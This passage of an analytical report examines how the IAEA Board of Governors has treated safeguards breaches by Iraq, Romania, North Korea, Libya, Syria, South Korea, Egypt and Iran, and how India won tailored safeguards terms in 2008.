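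Blix reported to the Board anyway, because Iraq had also breached its agreement with the Agency. All five permanent members of the Council co-sponsored the resolution that found Iraq in non-compliance. Iraq cast the only vote against it, and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstained. The referral gave the Council little new information. It is also weak evidence of how the Board would have treated Iraq without the war, since inspectors had visited the country's declared sites for years without uncovering the programme.

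Iraq took far longer to clear its name. The Council ended the Agency's special mandate there in 2007 but did not declare the country back in compliance. Findlay reports that when American officials asked in 2009 how to close the case, the Agency's legal adviser told them there was no set process. A favourable letter from Amano eventually helped the Council lift its remaining weapons-related sanctions in December 2010. A government facing referral might reasonably worry about how it will get off the Council's agenda.

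In April 1992 Romania's new government discovered that scientists under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist dictator overthrown in 1989, had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. That is about one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. The government itself requested a special inspection, which confirmed its account. Mohamed ElBaradei, then an adviser to Blix, later wrote that the government wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further.

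Blix told the Board that small quantities did not excuse a state from observing its agreement scrupulously. The Board accepted that Romania had corrected the breach, but asked him to report it to the Council "for information purposes". Romania's case therefore reached the Council even though the amount was tiny and Romania had co-operated fully.

### China and North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but it took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in 1992, the first gap they found between its declaration and their measurements was about 60 grams of plutonium, below the Agency's 100-gram threshold for a formal discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, argued for telling the Director General anyway, because he suspected there was more and North Korea had been evasive.

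The Secretariat initially gave North Korea the benefit of the doubt. Blix telephoned his chief inspector at the Yongbyon nuclear centre and asked him to press for an amended declaration. He later proposed "visits" to the suspected waste stores because "special inspection" sounded more threatening. North Korea refused access. After the Board supported Blix's demand for a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

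China had gone along with that demand, but on 1 April it and Libya voted against finding North Korea in non-compliance and referring it to the Security Council. India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. The Board still made the finding and the referral, but China had much more influence in the Council. The Council first issued a mild statement. In May it passed a resolution that "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China opposed demanding compliance. The resolution contained no sanctions.

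The United States then took over the negotiations. In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. A year later it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing how much plutonium it had made. The Board cut off most technical assistance to North Korea and reported the country again, and North Korea left the Agency. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the main plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze but never settled the original question about past production.

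The referral added to the pressure that produced the deal, and the resulting freeze lasted eight years. But the Agency had no part in negotiating the deal, which postponed full inspection. ElBaradei called the result "politically and legally awkward", because North Korea remained in breach of its safeguards agreement while it carried out the deal with Washington.

The deal collapsed after the United States said in October 2002 that North Korea had acknowledged a secret enrichment programme. That December, North Korea told the inspectors to leave. In January 2003 it withdrew from the treaty and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had used up the rest of the three-month period in 1993.

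This time the Board voted by 31 to none to report North Korea to the Security Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining and China in favour. The Council could not agree on a course of action. China preferred negotiations and later that year began hosting the Six-Party Talks, which included both Koreas, Japan, Russia and the United States. The Council imposed sanctions, with China's support, only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for more sanctions. China could support the Board's referral without losing control over the consequences because it could veto any Council resolution that followed.

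A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty can claim that inspectors have no further rights there, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. When North Korea made this claim, the IAEA rejected it and continued to treat the agreement as binding, but could not make North Korea readmit inspectors. The older item-specific agreements are stronger in this respect because safeguards on the material they cover continue after a state leaves the treaty.

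Pierre Goldschmidt, a Belgian engineer who headed the Agency's safeguards department until 2005, wants the Council to settle its response before the next case. His *Safeguards Noncompliance* proposes a standing resolution that would treat withdrawal after a finding of non-compliance as a threat to international peace. The Agency would seal and later remove equipment and material that the state had obtained under safeguards. If the state refused, other countries would suspend military co-operation with it.

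He argues that such rules would be easier to negotiate before anyone knew which state they would affect. I am less confident, because a permanent member can guess that one of its friends may someday be accused. In September 2009 the Council emphasised that breaches must come to its attention, but adopted no automatic response.

### Libya's reward and Syria's protection

Libya announced in December 2003, after nine months of secret negotiations with the United States and Britain, that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Its openness was real but came under pressure, since the two governments had arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya that October. Inspectors learned that Libya had bought centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges enrich) and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

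The Board found Libya in non-compliance by consensus in March 2004. It asked Director General ElBaradei to report the finding to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and commended Libya for its corrective action. The Council's president welcomed Libya's decision to disarm. The United States restored relations over the next two years, and in January 2008 Libya took an elected seat on the Council (Goldschmidt 2009, *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*). A referral therefore need not lead to punishment, although Libya's welcome had a lot to do with the bargain it had already struck with two permanent members.

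After Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, Syria cleared the ruins. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their swabs contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria then refused further visits there and access to other suspected sites. Goldschmidt thought that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to comply or face a special inspection, but the Agency never requested one.

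In May 2011 Amano reported that a building in Syria, destroyed years earlier, was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Security Council discussed the matter in July and took no action. In 2025, without any action by the Council, the new government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad's agreed to admit inspectors to suspected sites.

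Findlay finds that support for the first findings of violations fell from 31 votes on Iraq to 28 on North Korea, 22 on Iran and 17 on Syria, which he calls stark evidence of growing politicisation. The trend is real, but his comparison leaves out the consensus on Libya and the 31 votes against North Korea in 2003. The evidence also differed, since Iraq's programme was obvious by 1991, while Syria's reactor had been destroyed before any inspector saw it.

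### What South Korea did

South Korea tried to develop nuclear weapons in the 1970s, until American pressure stopped it. The later experiments took place at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes them in detail.

In 1981 scientists placed five small rods containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul for 82 days. The following spring they dissolved the rods and tried to separate the plutonium. The rods had produced about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. South Korea estimated that under 40 milligrams ended up in the resulting solution. About 98 per cent of the plutonium was plutonium-239, the isotope best suited to weapons.

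South Korea also sent the Agency false accounts. Its inventory still listed the rods as being in the reactor after the scientists had dissolved them. In 1983 the country reported them as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated.

The institute also produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it, and used a little of it in laser enrichment experiments. In this method, scientists vaporise uranium and tune the laser to affect mainly the uranium-235 atoms, which they can then draw off. In early 2000 the institute used 3.5 kilograms of the metal to obtain 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 10 per cent and a peak of 77 per cent. The peak drew attention because weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent, but the whole product contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

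What the scientists had learned mattered more than the amounts. They had tested both ways of making bomb material, and some of the work was recent.

### Years of denial

Swabs that inspectors took at the Seoul laboratory in 1997 contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The Agency treated the result with caution because environmental sampling at such laboratories was new. When it raised the subject in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment only in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the first result.

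South Korea was also slow to reveal its laser work. It refused requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, which it was entitled to do because the Agency had asked for the visits as voluntary transparency measures. Its Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004. In March it admitted inspectors but did not allow them to take swabs. It continued to say that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. It declared the enrichment experiments on 23 August.

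South Korea's declaration was less spontaneous than Romania's, because South Korea had just accepted the Additional Protocol and expected inspectors to return to take swab samples. After the declaration, it co-operated actively. It gave inspectors access to scientists, records and dismantled equipment, although it could not produce operating records for the plutonium experiment.

The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge, which is plausible for the laser work. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the research institute did not tell its ministry about the enrichment until June 2004, and seems to have thought it could hide such a small amount. But a safeguards agreement binds the state, which must know what its laboratories do with uranium. The government's ignorance also does not easily explain the false accounts from the 1980s,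 unless the institute deceived the officials who sent them.

### The campaign before the Board met

ElBaradei told the Board in September 2004 that South Korea's unreported experiments were "a matter of serious concern". South Korea then launched what Goldschmidt calls a major diplomatic offensive, insisting that its government had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them.

Other circumstances favoured South Korea. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more serious, so referring South Korea would have been hard to explain. South Korea was also taking part in the Six-Party Talks over North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty. Goldschmidt thinks these political considerations played a dominant role in the decision not to refer it.

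The United States had an interest in leniency towards South Korea, but so did other governments. Britain, France and Germany had reached an agreement with Iran that November to suspend its enrichment, and were trying to keep Iran's case at the IAEA and out of the Security Council. Referring South Korea for work on a much smaller scale would have undermined that effort. The decision was political, but there is little sign that the United States imposed it on the Board.

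On 26 November the Board approved a conclusion by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, instead of a resolution. The Board shared ElBaradei's serious concern but noted that the quantities "have not been significant" and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). It welcomed South Korea's corrective action and co-operation. The conclusion did not mention non-compliance, so the Board had no duty to report the case to the Security Council.

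### Egypt gets the same treatment

In 2004 the Agency found scientific publications that pointed to nuclear work Egypt had not declared. Egypt had 67 kilograms of undeclared imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. These are steps towards separating bomb material, but Egypt did not separate any.

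Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations for small research quantities. In February 2005 ElBaradei called its failures "a matter of concern", dropping the word "serious" that he had used about South Korea. The milder wording invited suspicion because he is Egyptian, but it is defensible because Egypt had not enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and had published some of the work. The Board again settled for a chair's conclusion, and unlike in South Korea's case, it did not ask for the report to be made public.

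Goldschmidt rejects publication as an excuse, since a state with a secret programme could otherwise publish a paper about one experiment and call the rest an oversight. He also doubts that a violation is trivial just because it involves a small quantity of material. Iran tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, and the Board did not consider that trivial.

### Must the Board report every breach?

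Those who favour strict enforcement rely on Article XII.C, which makes reporting mandatory, a point stressed on the New Paradigms Forum, the website of former American official Christopher Ford. Under the same article, inspectors must determine whether a state is complying with the conditions of its agreement. On the strictest reading, any failure to meet those conditions is non-compliance, so the Board must find non-compliance once inspectors have established the facts.

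Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. But he argues that South Korea and Egypt had plainly failed to comply, so the decision not to report them to the Security Council could be taken to mean that such breaches do not count as non-compliance. He wants every special report on a state's safeguards problems to be treated as a report of non-compliance unless the Secretariat explicitly says otherwise. He also proposed that the Board reopen both cases, find the two states in non-compliance and inform the Security Council without asking it to act.

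The Secretariat's language added to the confusion. Blix had used "non-compliance" in his reports, but from 2003 ElBaradei wrote of "breaches" or "failures to report" and left the Board to decide whether they constituted non-compliance. Findlay approves of the change because it keeps the Secretariat's role technical and makes governments take responsibility. Goldschmidt thinks the vagueness may have politicised work that should have been purely factual, and recalls that ElBaradei himself called for "zero tolerance" of non-compliance in 2002.

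John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, gave the fullest reply in *Defining Noncompliance*. He concedes that the Statute's wording seems to cover every breach, but argues that nobody could apply it that way because minor cases would fill the Council's agenda and trivialise the idea of non-compliance. The Statute also leaves the finding of non-compliance to the Board, which must therefore judge whether a breach has actual or potential significance for weapons.

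He would consider whether the state had diverted material towards a possible weapon, whether it had enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and whether it meant to expand the work. He would also consider whether the breaches formed a pattern, whether the state obstructed inspectors, and its wider record. By these standards, he sees evidence of a weapons purpose in Romania but none in South Korea or Egypt. This is the best available explanation for why Romania's 100 milligrams were reported to the Council and South Korea's experiments were not.

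But Carlson also records no obstruction by South Korea. This is generous, given the country's denials about plutonium, false accounts and refusal to allow swabs. Goldschmidt lists South Korea among the countries whose refusals of access or sampling turned out to be a sign of undeclared work.

I think Carlson is right about the Board's legal discretion, and Goldschmidt is right that the Board used it inconsistently. The size of a breach and its connection to weapons are relevant to whether it deserves a finding. A state's later honesty and corrections cannot change whether the breach occurred, but they should affect what the Board asks the Council to do. The Board had already recognised them by reporting Romania and Libya for information only, and it could have done the same for South Korea.

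South Korea disclosed its laser work soon after accepting the Additional Protocol, so a referral to the Security Council might have discouraged other states from accepting the protocol or from declaring old mistakes. Goldschmidt later suggested a compromise, a formal resolution of concern without a finding of non-compliance. Australia had proposed written guidelines in 2004, but the Board had not adopted any by 2009. Findlay doubts that guidelines would settle the cases that matter most, where the evidence is suspicious but inconclusive.

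South Korea and Egypt also fared differently after the Board did not refer their cases to the Security Council. South Korea had an additional protocol in force, which allowed the Agency to conclude for 2007 that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. Egypt had no such protocol, and the Agency said in its report for 2008 that it still could not explain particles of highly enriched uranium found at the Inshas research centre.

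## Why was Iran reported in 2006 and again in 2026?

When the Board decided not to find South Korea in non-compliance in November 2004, it had known for a year about more extensive breaches in Iran and had not made a finding there either. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006. Almost 20 years after the first finding, the Board made a second in June 2025, and it referred Iran again in September 2026.

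### What inspectors found in 2003

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Iran planned to install some 50,000 centrifuges in underground halls at Natanz. At the time, Iran had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so keeping the construction quiet was not in itself a breach. In February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to declare a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

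ElBaradei described the breaches, which concerned nuclear material, in a November 2003 report. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds from China in 1991 without telling the Agency. It had used some of the uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges at a Tehran workshop, the Kalaye Electric Company, but at first told inspectors that the missing gas had leaked from its cylinders. It had also enriched a little uranium with lasers and separated a small amount of plutonium. Iran delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric for months while it refurbished the building, but the swabs still picked up enriched uranium.

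The quantities of nuclear material were small, as in South Korea, but Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and was preparing to use them on an industrial scale. ElBaradei wrote that Iran had breached its obligations, but that he had so far seen no evidence linking the hidden work to a weapons programme.

### Why the first finding took two years

In November 2003 the United States wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance, but Britain, France and Germany had just made a deal with Iran that depended on the Board not doing so. Their foreign ministers had flown to Tehran in October, where Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, sign an Additional Protocol and answer the inspectors' questions. In return, the three countries would try to keep the case at the IAEA and out of the Security Council. They feared that a referral would end Iran's co-operation and, only months after the invasion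 of Iraq, might be a first step towards another American war.

The Board therefore "strongly deplored" Iran's past failures without calling them non-compliance, which would have obliged it to report them. It passed seven resolutions on Iran between September 2003 and August 2005, all without a vote.

The suspension broke down once in a dispute over what it covered, and the Europeans renegotiated it in Paris in November 2004. In August 2005 Iran rejected their offer of a long-term settlement and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. The restart broke a promise that the Board had described as voluntary, but it did not breach the safeguards agreement, because inspectors were monitoring the plant.

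On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. The resolution cited the breaches in ElBaradei's report of November 2003, so the Board had known the central facts for 22 months. The resolution set no date for reporting Iran to the Security Council, which gave Iran a last chance to return to the suspension.

Iran resumed centrifuge work at Natanz in January 2006. At the end of that month, the foreign ministers of the UN Security Council's five permanent members met in London and agreed that the Board should report Iran to the Council, but that the Council should wait until March before acting. With that delay agreed, Russia and China voted for the referral on 4 February, and it passed by 27 votes to three, with five abstentions. Egypt also made its support conditional on a line linking the Iranian case to the goal of a Middle East free of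 weapons of mass destruction, an implicit reference to Israel.

### Sanctions, then a deal

The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006, which turned the voluntary suspension into a legal duty. It imposed sanctions unanimously that December and added to them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for every round after weakening the drafts, and Russia secured an exemption for the power reactor it was building at Bushehr.

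Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in response to the referral. It was running a test cascade of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006 and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. The sanctions, together with American and European measures against Iran's oil trade, helped bring it to serious negotiations, but inspectors had less access to the country while its enrichment capacity grew.

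In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany. Iran accepted limits of 3.67 per cent on enrichment and 300 kilograms on its stock of low-enriched uranium, and applied the Additional Protocol again. The Security Council suspended its sanctions in Resolution 2231.

The deal also required an end to the Agency's inquiry into suspected weapons work. The inquiry had grown out of the "alleged studies" documents. On 15 December 2015, two weeks after the Director General confirmed weapons work up to 2003, the Board closed the item by consensus, although Iran had not answered every question. The Board chose not to let the finding about past work endanger the deal.

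Under the deal's "snapback" procedure, no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions suspended. Without one, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, while the Agency was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, but 13 of the Council's 15 members, including Britain and France, replied that it could not because it had left the deal. The UN sanctions stayed suspended.

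### Uranium at places Iran never declared

Documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 pointed inspectors to several sites. In early 2019 they took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse near the capital, and found particles of processed uranium. Iran refused access to two more places for months and admitted inspectors only after a Board resolution in June 2020. Samples taken there also contained uranium. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have left some of the traces, and argued that the Agency was reopening a matter the Board had closed in 2015.

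That argument has some force for the weapons work. But the Board had closed only an inquiry into suspected weapons activities, and Iran still had to declare its uranium, wherever and whenever it had used it. In May 2025 Grossi reported that three of the sites had been part of a structured, undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. He could not establish where all of the material was by then.

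Iran had meanwhile responded to the American exit by breaking the deal's limits one after another. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1 in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April.

On 12 June 2025 the Board made its second finding, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The Board based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to co-operate over the undeclared sites, as it recalled a year later in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the vote.

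The Board made its finding in 2025, before the strikes, and based it on older failures. Arms Control Today, in its October 2026 report on the referral, incorrectly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. The difference matters because, in that account, the Board condemned Iran for its conduct after an attack by two other states.

### No inspectors at the bombed plants

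On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the Agency. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and for a few weeks it looked as though inspectors might return. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report before each regular meeting on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of Iran's uranium. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. This chronology comes from a Persian version of Grossi's November 2026 report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

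The main worry is the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because nobody knows how much of the 440 kilograms survived the strikes. Al-Monitor reports that the Agency believes more than 200 kilograms are at a single site. Inspectors would normally check such material very often, because a state could quickly turn it into material for a bomb, but by November 2026 they had been unable to check it for about 17 months.

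Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the Agency about in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the attacks began. According to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, the Agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Modified Code 3.1 is meant to prevent such gaps in the Agency's knowledge.

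In January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that the declared material had stayed in peaceful use, and it drew no such conclusion for 2025. The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026 used two legal grounds. It recalled the previous year's finding of non-compliance, and it cited Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which matches paragraph 19 of the model, stating that the Agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion. The Board told Iran to declare its stock and let inspectors check it, and warned that it was ready to set a date for reporting Iran to the Security Council. Iran did neither, and the Board referred it on 9 September.

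### Who changed sides

The table shows every contested Board vote on Iran and the two most important decisions by consensus.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Deplores past breaches | Consensus | – | – | – |
| September 2005 | **Finding of non-compliance** | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
| February 2006 | **Referral** | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
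| November 2009 | Censure over a hidden enrichment plant at Fordow | 25 | 3 | 6 | Cuba, Malaysia, Venezuela |
| November 2011 | Concern about suspected weapons work | 32 | 2 | 1 | Cuba, Ecuador |
| September 2012 | Repeats that concern | 31 | 1 | 3 | Cuba |
| December 2015 | Closes the weapons inquiry | Consensus | – | – | – |
| June 2020 | Demands access to two sites | 25 | 2 | 7 | China, Russia |
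| June 2022 | Concern about unexplained uranium | 30 | 2 | 3 | China, Russia |
| November 2022 | Calls co-operation "essential and urgent" | 26 | 2 | 5 | China, Russia |
| June 2024 | Repeats the demand | 20 | 2 | 12 | China, Russia |
| November 2024 | Asks for a full assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| June 2025 | **Finding of non-compliance** | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
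| November 2025 | Asks for an account of the uranium stock | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| June 2026 | Demands a declaration and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | Not named in the text |
| September 2026 | **Referral** | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen abstained in September 2005 but voted yes the following February. Algeria and South Africa abstained both times. India voted yes both times, while it was negotiating its own nuclear agreement with Washington. The rest of the change in the vote came from turnover, since ten of the Board's 35 members had been replaced between the two votes.

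Russia and China made the larger switch later. They supported the resolutions of 2009, 2011 and 2012 but have opposed every contested one since June 2020. The American exit from the deal gave them an argument, since Iran first exceeded the deal's limits a year after the United States had left. Their other disputes with the West surely mattered too. At the Security Council in September 2026, for example, Britain's ambassador accused Russia of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine.

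Support for the resolutions grew again during the war. The same 35 governments sat on the Board in November 2025, June 2026 and early September 2026, and the yes votes rose from 19 to 21 to 23 as abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8. Two governments seem to have switched from abstaining to voting yes each time. The 19 votes of June 2025 were a majority of the whole Board, so that finding would have passed even if every abstaining and absent member had voted no.

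### The Security Council after the referral

When the second referral came, the sanctions it might have led to were already back in force. Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalise missile development, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). Russia and China consider the snapback invalid and hold that the sanctions ended when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

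Eight days after the Board's referral, the United States asked the Council to extend by a year the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members voted for the draft and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. The veto had less practical effect than the speeches suggested, because the panel had never had any members. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries had rejected eight candidates in April, and that the sanctions committee could not work because Council members had not agreed on a chair.

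Russia went further and denied that the Council could discuss Iran at all, saying that the Council had finished with the subject and removed it from its list of business (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). But Russia could not veto the discussion, because the Council decides procedural questions by any nine votes. On 27 October it adopted its agenda by 11 votes to two, with Russia and China opposed. Grossi then briefed the members and asked Iran for access (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026), but no decision followed. The General Assembly, which cannot overturn a veto, had debated the veto on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

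The Board discussed Iran again on 18 November, apparently without passing another resolution. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" that might let inspectors back in (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). So far the referral has produced no new measure against Iran. It may yet contribute to Iran's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iranian members of parliament were debating that month, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

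### Duty or politics?

The United States, Britain, France and Germany see the case as being about a duty Iran accepted when it joined the treaty. The American ambassador, Wells Griffith, speaking for all four, told the Board in September that "safeguards obligations are not optional". In November the four governments added that nothing technical prevented the inspectors' return and that Iran could not suspend its agreement on its own, the Arabic daily Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

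Iran, Russia and China replied in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and politicised a technical matter. Iran's mission in Vienna has gone further, calling the Board's findings "ultra vires", or beyond its powers, in a message reproduced in Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*. The legal objection is weak, given the Board's powers under Article XII.C. After the June 2025 finding, the Statute would have given more support to a complaint that the report was late than to an objection to reporting Iran at all.

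Their argument about access is stronger. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says it is "materially impossible" to give inspectors safe access to bombed buildings. Iran also objects to talks about monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, and it has complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Iran therefore has an understandable reason not to write down where its most valuable uranium is. China and Russia back Iran and want credible assurances against further attacks before verification fully resumes, according to a joint statement quoted in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* by Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel that belongs to Iran's ally Hezbollah.

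The danger of entering a bombed enrichment hall explains only part of the refusal, because inspectors have also been unable to visit declared facilities that nobody bombed, apart from Bushehr. Iran's conditions have also shifted. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, while its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in late November that the Agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Both men treated access as something to trade, which is close to Griffith's complaint.

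None of this shows that Iran has diverted its uranium. The Agency has said that it cannot tell, and from Vienna it could not distinguish a stock buried under rubble from one that somebody had removed.

### What the timing shows

The Board took 22 months to act on ElBaradei's 2003 report and then just over four more months to refer Iran. The second time, about six years passed between the first traces and the finding, and the referral came 15 months later. Romania's entire case took seven weeks.

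The evidence hardly explains why the Board acted when it did in 2005. The Board already knew of Iran's breaches, and acted when Iran restarted a plant that it was legally entitled to run. The evidence had more to do with the timing in 2025, when the Board acted less than two weeks after Grossi delivered his full assessment. But Western governments had requested that assessment with a deadline in mind, as their right to restore sanctions would expire that October. They had also held back before when talks looked promising. In March 2021 the Europeans dropped a draft resolution when Grossi announced that Iran had agreed to technical talks about the unexplained uranium particles.

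The long delays mostly helped Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Board is simply harsh towards Washington's enemies. For two years Iran avoided a finding that the United States badly wanted, because Britain, France and Germany thought they could get more by waiting. Delay can also be good policy, since the suspension that the Europeans negotiated in 2003 kept Natanz idle for much of the next two years.

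To avoid a referral in the winter of 2005–06, Iran would have had to stop enriching uranium, which its safeguards agreement never required. A country that had broken the same rules but had no enrichment programme worth bargaining over would have had much less to offer the Board in exchange. The demands of June 2026 were easier to defend because an inventory of nuclear material and access to check it are the core of every comprehensive safeguards agreement. By then, however, one of the four governments proposing the referral had bombed the facilities it wanted inspected.

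## How did India win its own safeguards terms in 2008?

India voted to find Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and to refer it to the Security Council in 2006. At the time, India was seeking access to nuclear trade, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, and kept most of its reactors closed to inspectors. With American help, it got that access in September 2008, along with a safeguards agreement written for it alone.

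### The rule and the promise

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group decided that states without nuclear weapons could buy reactors and fuel only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains that this rule applied to India, despite its weapons, because it had missed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date for counting as a nuclear-weapon state. By 2007 Indian mines could not supply enough uranium, and the country's nuclear power stations were running well below capacity.

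On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush promised that he would ask Congress to change American law and would persuade other nuclear suppliers to make an exception for India, according to the Congressional Research Service. In return, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol.

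India's separation plan, announced in March 2006, would put 14 of its 22 thermal reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards by 2014. This would raise the inspected share of their capacity from 19 to 65 per cent, according to Oneindia's *14 thermal reactors to be put under IAEA guards* (2006). Only eight of the 14 were new commitments, because inspectors already covered four and Russia had sold India two more on condition of inspection.

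The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did the fast breeder programme, which is meant to produce more plutonium than it uses. India also chose to close CIRUS rather than admit inspectors. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) explained that the weapons programme had grown out of the power programme, so it was hard to say which plants were purely civilian. The government assured Parliament that the plan would not constrain it "in any way" in building new facilities, civilian or military.

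Congress acted first with the Hyde Act of December 2006, which let the president exempt India from the American legal requirement for comprehensive safeguards. Trade would still end if India tested another weapon, unless the president intervened.

### An agreement with an empty list

The safeguards agreement nearly brought down Singh's government. Left-wing parties withdrew their support in July 2008 over his decision to take the text to the IAEA, and he survived a confidence vote on 22 July. The Board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August, Rediff reported. It had little reason to refuse, because the agreement added inspections without removing any. The suppliers had to decide the harder question of whether other countries should trade with India.

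When India signed the agreement in February 2009, the annex for listing safeguarded facilities was an empty table, as reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). India adds facilities "on the basis of its sole determination", and each comes under safeguards on the day the Agency receives India's letter.

The agreement also covers imports that a supplier wants inspected, and any plutonium India makes with them. If India moves such material to an unlisted plant, inspectors can follow it there for as long as it stays, but they have no right to look elsewhere. Paragraph 5 forbids the Agency from hindering India's use of material and technology that India developed independently "for its own purposes", which in practice protects the weapons programme.

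| | Comprehensive agreement | India's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Facilities India lists, certain imports, and material produced with either |
| Search for undeclared material | Yes | No |
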